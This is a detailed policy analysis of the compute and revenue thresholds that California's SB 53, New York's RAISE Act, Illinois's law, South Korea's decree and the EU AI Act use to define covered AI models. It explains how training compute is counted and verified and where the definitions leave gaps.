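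South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies its safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets that level at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the technology is and how seriously the system could affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Because the figure is not in the statute, the government can change it without going back to parliament. A company's size matters only for a separate duty, which requires larger foreign companies to appoint a local representative.

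No official in California can do either of these things, and the states that copied California put the number in their statutes too.

| Law | Description | Training compute | Size, cost or reach | Who can adjust or designate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, upper tier | General-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced | Presumption above 10^25 | Business and end users count towards designation | Commission designates models and can amend the threshold |
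| California: SB 53 | Foundation model: broad data, general output, many tasks | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Follows California | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Legislature; a state department makes rules under the Act |
| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Follows California | Above 10^26 | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Legislature |
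| South Korea: AI Basic Act and decree | AI system using the most advanced technology and posing serious risk | At least 10^26 | None for the safety duties | Government, by decree |

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a covered model down before training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

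Much of Newsom's veto message is about the bill's definition. Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The first objection points towards a law that covers small models as well as large ones, and the second towards a law that regulates uses and hardly needs a definition of advanced models.

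The expert group that Newsom then convened gave more usable advice. Its report sorts thresholds into four kinds by what they measure: the developer (its headcount, say), the cost of making the model, the model's performance on tests, or its impact once people use it. The experts recommended choosing the kind that fits a law's purpose. For safety laws, they saw most promise in test results and observed impact, but doubted that existing tests were trustworthy enough to use in law. They thought compute might serve best as "an initial filter", an easy way to find developers who may deserve a closer look. They cautioned against measures of company size, which could miss small but influential developers such as DeepSeek and catch large firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to replace a metric, as well as update the threshold value.

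Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, added a new frontier AI law to SB 53 in July 2025. That text used a single threshold, defining a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the Attorney General could redefine the term by regulation, using capabilities or money instead of compute. But if the Attorney General found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, also posed a catastrophic risk, the only option was to report this to the legislature with a proposal.

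The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that the threshold covered only companies spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that the Attorney General's power followed the experts' advice to keep thresholds adaptable.

On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee added a second threshold, annual revenue above $100 million. It took the figure from a transparency proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published nine days earlier. In its analysis, the committee presented the change as a response to the experts' warning that compute alone is an imperfect measure. This was odd, because the experts had specifically cautioned against measures of company size. Since the law would cover only developers that met both thresholds, adding the second could only take developers out of it. The change could spare start-ups, which was the committee's other stated aim, but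 it could not bring in a small company with a dangerous model.

Trade groups criticized SB 53's definition on several grounds. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected to an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". SB 1047 had such a threshold, but SB 53 did not, and its new $100 million figure was for revenue. The group wanted a definition based on a model's capabilities, uses and deployment setting.

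The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups made a more careful case in a joint letter. They argued that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, that a compute threshold would soon be obsolete, and that the bill never defined a "frontier" model. They also opposed giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority" to decide whom the law covered. As alternatives, they mentioned an annual review by a legislative committee and wording that anticipated national or international capability benchmarks. It is hard to tell how much these groups wanted the law to reach small developers, since they also warned against stifling innovation where resources are scarce.

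The September text gave the trade groups some of what they wanted. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), presents the removal of the Attorney General's power and the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million as concessions to the opposition. The text also added a definition of "frontier model", but it kept the old compute threshold and changed only the name.

In the letters that the committee printed, no one asked for $500 million, and the Chamber of Commerce's coalition still argued that the law should focus on "model risk, not developer size". Anthropic, by then a supporter, praised the exemptions for smaller companies but did not mention a figure. The number went against both the experts' advice and the coalition's written argument, whoever proposed it.

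The September text raised the revenue line, but it also extended the law to smaller companies by splitting developers into two tiers. Under the July amendments, a company with $50 million in revenue had no duties even if it trained the largest model in the world. Under the final law, the same company is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million gained most from the change, because they now have only these lighter duties.

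Another change reduced coverage at the largest companies. In July the threshold applied to developers, and their duties covered all their foundation models, although they could exclude some by explaining why those posed no serious risk. In September the threshold applied to individual models instead, so a large company's smaller models now fall outside the definition without the company having to explain why.

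Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law does little to meet his objections about scope, since it still covers only the largest models and reserves its main duties for the richest companies. But it imposes a lighter burden, which apparently made a crude definition easier to accept. It does not ban the release of risky models or require audits, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas SB 1047's could have reached 30% of the cost of computing for a repeat offence.

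### Copies in New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 had any frontier provisions. The RAISE Act's drafters stayed closer to SB 1047. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), that version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A "large developer" was one that had trained at least one such model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models.

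Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill put broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The objection is surprising because the bill's definition included two numbers, but the legislature responded by adopting California's text. According to the official text on the New York State Senate's page for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the amendment repeals the whole article that the legislature had just added and inserts a new one.

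The final version of New York's RAISE Act follows California's law on which models it covers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment replaces the compute test for large developers with a revenue test. This narrows the group with extra duties, and the firm expects it to ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. Unlike California's law, the amended Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so an agency will have at least some say in how the definition works in practice. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

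The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* starts from California's text. It repeats the definition of a foundation model and slightly changes what counts as deployment. In California, a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to outsiders mainly for developing or evaluating it, and the Illinois bill adds "researching" to those purposes.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the duty to publish a safety framework from 2028. The law's main innovation is in the duties it imposes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York requires. California's SB 53 would have required audits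 from 2030, but the September amendments removed them. Illinois therefore attaches a heavier burden to the same definition than California's legislators did when they settled on it.

*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a "state-driven national standard". This is a fair description of the definitions, because a developer that has worked out whether California's definition covers it has largely done so for New York and Illinois too. But each state sets the threshold in its own law, so if California's legislature changed it, New York and Illinois would keep 10^26 until their own legislatures acted.

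### Federal bills

The bills before Congress draw the line in different ways. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Sanders and Casar's bill describes what a system can do, without giving a number, and the defence bill lets the Secretary of Defense choose the models. A model could be covered by any one of these bills and not the others.

Congress can expressly override state definitions. Otherwise, federal law prevails only where it conflicts with state law or where Congress has left no room for state regulation. A company can usually comply with two reporting duties at once, even if they cover different models, so a federal bill with a different definition but no clause overriding state law would probably leave California's definition in force.

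California's legislators planned for a federal law. According to the committee's September analysis, the state's Office of Emergency Services may recognise federal incident-reporting rules as an alternative to its own if they are at least as strict. A developer could then report under the federal rules, while the state definition would still determine who owes the other duties. SB 53 also prevents Californian cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves.

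### Is a compute line arbitrary?

The threshold of 10^26 operations is arbitrary in the sense that nothing distinguishes a model just above it from one just below, and the choice of a round power of ten suggests that nobody calculated it from a level of danger. But this is a weak objection, because a threshold has to be set somewhere, and speed limits and the revenue threshold are arbitrary in the same way.

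The Chamber of Commerce's coalition made a better objection, that compute is so loosely related to risk that moving the threshold cannot fix the problem. A lower threshold covers more harmless models, and a higher one misses more dangerous ones. The standard reply is that compute is inexpensive to measure, known early, and open to checking by outsiders. Compute does have the advantage on cost and timing, since developers estimate it when they budget for training, whereas the Chamber of Progress's preferred test often could not be applied until the model was finished.

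The weakest claim for compute thresholds is that they can be checked, and California dropped a proposed rule that would have helped. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to do so, and keep records for seven years. The state could have compared those records with what developers declared. SB 53 kept the compute threshold but has no such rule, so an outsider who doubts a developer's figure has little to compare it with beyond estimates. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for companies that publish audited accounts, but it doesn't measure anything about the model.

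How much this matters depends on what the definition triggers. If a model lands just above the line by accident, its developer in California has to publish some documents, which is a tolerable burden for a simple rule. Missing a dangerous model below the line is a more serious error, because the state then gets no report on it. The experts' idea of an initial filter would limit both errors, since someone would examine the models it selects and could add models it misses. The AI Act comes closest to this, with a presumption that providers can contest and a power to designate models below the threshold. This approach needs a regulator with the staff and expertise to examine individual models, and California's legislators removed such a body from their bill.

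## How training compute is counted

Developers calculate their own training compute, and small differences in method can determine whether a large model is above or below a legal threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex that lists what providers should count and gives two ways to estimate the total. California's legislature wrote one sentence on what to include and did not specify a method.

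### From chips or from parameters

One method starts from the hardware. A provider multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the average share of that speed they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 28 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they average well below peak speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, at 20% to 60% for language models. At 40% utilisation, this run comes to 9.7 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold, while at 45% it comes to 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds it.

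The other method starts from the model's design. A dense language model uses all its parameters on every token. Its training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (P) multiplied by the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about four.

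Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which falls between the EU's two thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is far above the EU's upper threshold and just under California's.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token. The Commission offers its short formula, in which P is the total number of parameters, only for dense models. For a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters. The Commission's more general approach, which multiplies the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, gives the same answer. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion parameters per token, training it on the same data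 would take 9.6 × 10^24 operations, putting it below even the European threshold for systemic risk.

### How exact the figure has to be

The short formula leaves out some computation, such as the extra operations that long texts require, but it gives close estimates for models whose design is public. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

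The European Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report and document their assumptions. The margin makes no difference for the smaller of the two dense models, because 6.3 × 10^24 plus 30% is 8.2 × 10^24, which is still below the EU threshold. For the larger one, a reported 9.6 × 10^25 could mean an actual figure anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU threshold, but it falls on both sides of California's, and California's statute does not set a margin.

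The two methods can also give different results. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's margin. They proposed that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). If a provider gets 8.5 × 10^24 from the model's design and 1.2 × 10^25 from its hardware records, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25, which would put the model over the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this proposal, so the provider can report the lower figure if it honestly thinks that is the better estimate.

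Chips can also work with shorter, less precise numbers, which roughly doubles their speed each time the length halves. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so a run that switches to numbers half as long can reach the threshold in about half the time. But the AI Act itself refers only to floating-point operations, while California's statute also covers integer operations. The difference would matter if a developer did most of its training in integer arithmetic. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, advised the EU to just say "operations".

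### What goes into the total

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute. A recital explains that this includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the long initial run on broad data), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The Commission generalizes this, saying providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It also tells them to keep counting after release, because it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

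California's total is cumulative too. Developers must count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model adds 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning, the total rises from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model. This adds only about 5%, far less than the error the Commission accepts in an estimate.

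Post-training used to add little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but they cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent around 20% of R1's compute after pre-training.

| Computation | EU, upper threshold | California |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, apart from training the separate model that scores attempts | Counts |
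| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data are publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments and exploratory runs | Do not count | Not mentioned |
| Merging models | Compute behind all the merged weights counts | Not mentioned, though merging may be a "material modification" |
| Distillation (training on a larger model's outputs) | Training the larger model does not count | Not mentioned |
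| Evaluations and safety testing | Do not count | Not mentioned |

California's list may not be complete, since the statute lists what the total "shall include" but lists no exclusions. The European list applies only to the upper threshold. For the 10^23 criterion and for other models without systemic risk, providers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

How to treat synthetic data was the hardest of these choices. Erben and colleagues wanted to leave out reusable synthetic data, partly because a developer may generate ten answers or a hundred to keep one, so equally useful data can take very different amounts of compute to produce. The Commission decided that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because nobody can reliably tell it apart from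 other public data. This wording apparently lets a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, which the Commission is very unlikely to have intended.

Generating training data can take more compute than learning from it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned from games against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models in a similar way, by having them generate many attempts and learn from the results.

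The Commission's rule can give merged models a compute total that overstates their capabilities. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and joins them into a mixture of experts. The Commission counts the compute behind all the weights, which gives 9 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 9 × 10^24, because merging mostly reuses abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could exploit their method by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they had seen no sign of this.

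### The one-third rule

The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is 2.1 × 10^24. By the short formula, a company would have to train all the model's parameters on more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed that. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently exceed the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

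The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would have covered light changes to large models but not heavy changes to small ones.

If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this fallback is about 63 times lower than the normal limit, and a company would reach it after roughly 80 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. The company therefore has a strong reason to find out how much data the original developer used.

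A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and its new training data. The burden is heavier if the original model had systemic risk, because the modified version is then presumed to have it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission. A modification could also push a smaller model over the threshold. The Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds on, so the modifier would presumably have to include the original training. Adding 4 × 10^24 operations to the 70-billion-parameter model would bring its total to 1.03 × 10^25.

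Compute is a rather poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on good synthetic data, using about 2% of the original compute, raised a small model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%. The improvement was in one skill, but a regulator might want to know about an equally narrow improvement in a dangerous skill.

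California has no one-third rule, and its definitions may leave a gap. Suppose one company trains the 400-billion-parameter model and sells it to another, which adds the 5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model seems to be a frontier model, because the total includes the original run. But a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold of 10^26 operations. Neither company reached that threshold alone, so on one reading neither is a frontier developer. A court might avoid this result by attributing the original run to the second company.

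### Ways to stay below a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to build a capable model without crossing a threshold: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute when the model answers. The paper predates the Guidelines and SB 53, and the cumulative rules have since closed some of these gaps.

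President Biden's order did not say whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer could have stopped training just below that number and called the rest fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. They derived this figure from published scaling data, in which about 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest change that stands out from random variation. The EU and California now count all of a developer's own fine-tuning. Under the EU's one-third rule, an outside company becomes a provider only if its additional training uses more than a third of the original compute, which is more than twice the proposed 15%.

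Reuse is harder to deal with. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar techniques can cut the compute needed for a given ability by up to a factor of ten. The estimate is shaky because it relies on small, old models, and in one of their own comparisons the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Even that saving would cut a model's training compute from 2 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24.

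The Commission counts the operations a teacher model uses to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If the 400-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens for a student model, the student's total would rise by about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two operations per parameter per token. The 9.6 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher would not count. A developer could therefore keep the teacher in-house and sell a student whose total stays below 10^25.

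Pistillo and Villalobos suggested covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The Commission did neither. It might still argue that the student and the teacher are the same model, because it treats whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run as one model and mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the boundary. That argument does not fit well with the instruction to leave out the teacher's compute.

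Expansion means using a trained model's parameters as part of a larger network and then training the whole network. The Commission counts the compute used to train the original parameters, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large run into two smaller ones. However, Pistillo and Villalobos report that expansion takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a model from scratch, and a count of operations cannot include the ones that expansion avoids. To compensate, they would lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24 operations, or even 2 × 10^24.

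### Compute at inference

The cumulative rules do not count the compute a model uses at inference, when it answers a request. A developer can increase this compute by having a model reason at length, or produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about 100 times more training compute. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more compute per request could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute. They would convert the extra inference compute into its training equivalent and add it to the total, so a model trained with 10^24 operations could count as one trained with 10^26.

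This would be hard to administer. The exchange rate varies by task, the same model can run with more or less computation for different customers, and a customer may set the amount without the developer's knowledge. For similar reasons, Erben and colleagues exclude inference from a threshold aimed at developers, except where a developer uses it during training. Cost also limits how much computation goes into inference, since the developer pays for training once but for inference on every request. That limit is less useful if the concern is a single attacker willing to pay for a few very expensive answers.

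In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that neither the AI Act's compute threshold nor the one in President Biden's order attached any duty to inference. California's definition of a frontier model does not mention inference either. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first screen and add controls on deployed models. Commercial providers already have many of the tools these controls need, but the tools work mainly when the company running the model cooperates. In the meantime, the EU can use the Commission's power to designate models.

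### Checking a developer's figure

All of this depends on developers reporting honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU and the United States have relied on self-reported figures and that neither has set up an independent technical check. A provider that notifies the Commission must give its estimate to two significant figures and explain how it reached that estimate. A provider that concludes it is below the threshold does not have to notify anyone, although the AI Act generally requires it to record its training compute and provide the record on request.

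The easiest proposal to carry out is to compare estimates. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check a provider's hardware-based compute estimate against its parameter-based estimate, or against the energy used in training, and treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of a breach. This would catch carelessness more easily than fraud, because the provider supplies all the inputs and can make them agree. It also cannot settle close cases, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 operations and reported 9 × 10^24 would not stand out.

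Cloud companies could provide independent evidence, since they already record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Ansari rates this check as ready to use, along with software that recognises training from patterns of power and network use. In tests on ten kinds of model, such software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer who is trying to hide the training. Cloud records also don't cover a company's own data centres. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission would need help from other governments there.

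Stronger checks would record evidence during training. Chips could carry tamper-resistant meters that count operations, or a developer could save snapshots of a model so that an inspector could rerun parts of the training and see whether the results match the snapshots. Ansari judges that both methods need more research, and cites an estimate that meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, followed by another four years before enough chips have them.

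Inspectors could visit data centres now, but visits take a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and EU law already provides some basis for these. For a model close to the threshold, an engineer who has seen the training logs may provide a better check than any outside calculation.

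## How the European Commission applies the AI Act's definition

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range, or how well a model must perform them, so a company with a small language model could not tell from the text whether it had any duties. The European Commission instead looks at how much compute the company used and what kind of output the model produces, which companies can mostly check in their own records.

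### From a phrase to a number

The Commission started from recital 98 of the Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", should count as general enough for the Act's definition. Recitals explain an EU law but create no duties of their own.

In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, proposed a test based on training compute. Under its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a model able to generate text or images would be presumed general-purpose if its training took more than 10^22 operations, and presumed not to be if its training took less. Evidence could overturn either presumption. The office ruled out testing capabilities more directly. It could not list the required tasks, because people use these models in too many ways, and it considered benchmarks "still too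 immature" for classifying models reliably. It also noted that recital 98 doesn't specify the amount of training data. Since compute reflects both a model's size and its amount of data, the office could use a single threshold to account for both.

The final Guidelines of July 2025 raised the figure to 10^23. In a footnote, the European Commission explains that academic groups and research non-profits had trained several of the small models it had used as reference points only for research. It decided that these models did not represent what the Act should cover.

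Under the Commission's short formula, a dense model with one billion parameters reaches 10^22 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. The Commission in effect set "a large amount of data" at ten times what its officials had assumed in April.

The Commission's criterion may be narrower than recital 98. The Guidelines list eight unnamed reference models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and only six of them exceed 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The largest used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. The recital still seems to cover this model, since it has nearly four times the one billion parameters that the recital mentions and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards.

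Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that the legal form also changed, from a rebuttable presumption in the draft to an "indicative" threshold in the final version. A company whose model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP no longer has to rebut a presumption, though it would still be wise to keep evidence that its model is narrow.

The Commission also revised the list of outputs. A model now meets the criterion if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate either language, as text or speech, or images or video from text. The Commission treats language as the most important output because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Image and video models usually do fewer things, but they can produce a wide enough range of content to qualify.

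### Above the line but not general-purpose

Most of the examples in the Guidelines are exceptions. One example, a language model trained with 10^22 operations, falls outside the definition. All the others assume 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold.

| What the developer trained the model for | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language, using a broad range of text | Yes | Probably |
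| Transcribing speech | Yes, because it generates text | Not if that is all it does well |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, because it generates speech | Not if that is all it does well |
| Making music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | Not if that is all it does well |
| Making sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes | Not if that is all it does well |
| Sharpening or repairing images | Yes, according to the Commission | Not if that is all it does well |
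| Playing chess or video games | No | Not if that is all it does well |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | Not if that is all it does well |

A model that can only turn recordings into text meets the Commission's indicative criterion for general-purpose AI if its training compute is above the threshold, because its output is text. But it is not a general-purpose model, because it does not perform a wide range of tasks, as the statutory definition requires, and that definition prevails over the criterion.

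On a literal reading, the image sharpener does not meet the criterion, which covers only images generated from text, because it turns one image into a sharper one. The Commission reasons that the model meets the criterion because it "can generate images". If sharpening is all the model does well, it falls outside the definition whether or not it meets the criterion.

The April draft gave the example of a model trained only on code, whose provider could rebut the presumption because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final text omits this example and specifies that "text" includes code. A company whose model only writes software can still argue that the model is narrow, but it can no longer cite the Commission in support.

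All the exceptions described in the Guidelines are models that meet the compute threshold but are not general-purpose. The Commission says that a model below the threshold may exceptionally be general-purpose, but gives no example. Such a model is plausible, since distillation lets developers build capable models with relatively little compute.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a commentary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that "significant generality" remains undefined, probably to leave room for technical change. The criticism is fair but matters only for a minority of models. A typical chatbot developer can now rely on the compute figure alone, while the maker of a music generator still has to decide how many kinds of task its model can do.

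### Entering and leaving the upper tier

The Act provides a procedure as well as a threshold for models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the provision with the July 2026 amendments, sets out the steps.

A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold for presumed systemic risk. If it decides on 1 March to train a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission by 15 March, perhaps months before the model exists. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* tell providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts, and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. Companies file through EU SEND, a secure platform that, according to the Guidelines, keeps submissions confidential.

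The company may contest the classification on either of two grounds, but it has to send its arguments with the notification. If it notifies before training, it must argue from forecasts, and the Guidelines accept predicted benchmark scores.

One way a company can contest the presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP is to argue that its model will not match the most advanced models. The company bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and also considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. A company has a reasonable case if its model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and is forecast to have mediocre capabilities, but at 10^26 FLOP it would need very good evidence that the model's capabilities are that limited.

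The other argument is that the model poses no systemic risk despite its high-impact capabilities. This is hard to argue because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to find that a model poses no such risk. A company that has trained its model to refuse requests about weapons still has a model with systemic risk, and can use the refusals only to show that it is managing that risk.

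Contesting the classification does not suspend the company's duties. Before rejecting the company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and let it see the file and respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if the finished model performs much better than forecast.

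The Commission can also designate models for the upper tier, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Scientific Panel can prompt a designation with a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. In these cases, the provider's duties start when it learns of the decision. If the Commission designates a model because the provider failed to notify it, the duties date back to when the model met the condition for notification, and the provider may also face a fine.

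A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation based on Annex XIII, but not until six months after the decision, and only with new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 does not provide for this reassessment if the model was classified through the compute presumption. The provider of such a model can contest the classification only in its original notification, even though the model may fall far behind the frontier within two years.

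The Guidelines also leave a gap below the threshold. They treat a model as having systemic risk once its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, regardless of its compute. But a footnote limits the duty to notify to models that cross 10^25 operations and to large modifications of models already classed as having systemic risk. A developer that matched the most advanced models with 8 × 10^24 operations would therefore seem to have the duties that come with systemic risk without having to tell the Commission. The Commission would have to notice the model itself or learn about it from the Scientific Panel.

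### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline for publication. The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025, a year before it could fine anyone, but it appears to have published neither a list nor a designation by early December 2026. In October 2026, the Commission's page on Article 52 reproduced the duty and linked to the Guidelines, but not to any list. A law firm's research page describes a decision from May 2026, but no Commission page appears to confirm it, so it is best disregarded for now.

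Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the spokesperson Thomas Regnier warned at a press briefing on 11 September that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models. According to the German technology outlet heise, the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

Concern about trade secrets may explain part of the delay, since listing a model could reveal that its training took more than 10^25 operations. But the Act allows the Commission to withhold confidential details, and the names of well-known commercial models seem unlikely to be confidential.

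The Commission does not seem to have revised the Guidelines in 2026. In May, its page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) had only the July 2025 text, and in October the page on Article 52 still listed them without mentioning a new version. The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines when practical experience, market changes or court rulings make it necessary.

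### The first information requests

The European Commission planned to hold technical discussions with companies before using its formal powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, officials called these discussions their "first tool of choice" and said that in one important way nothing would change on 2 August 2026. Formal requests followed three weeks later.

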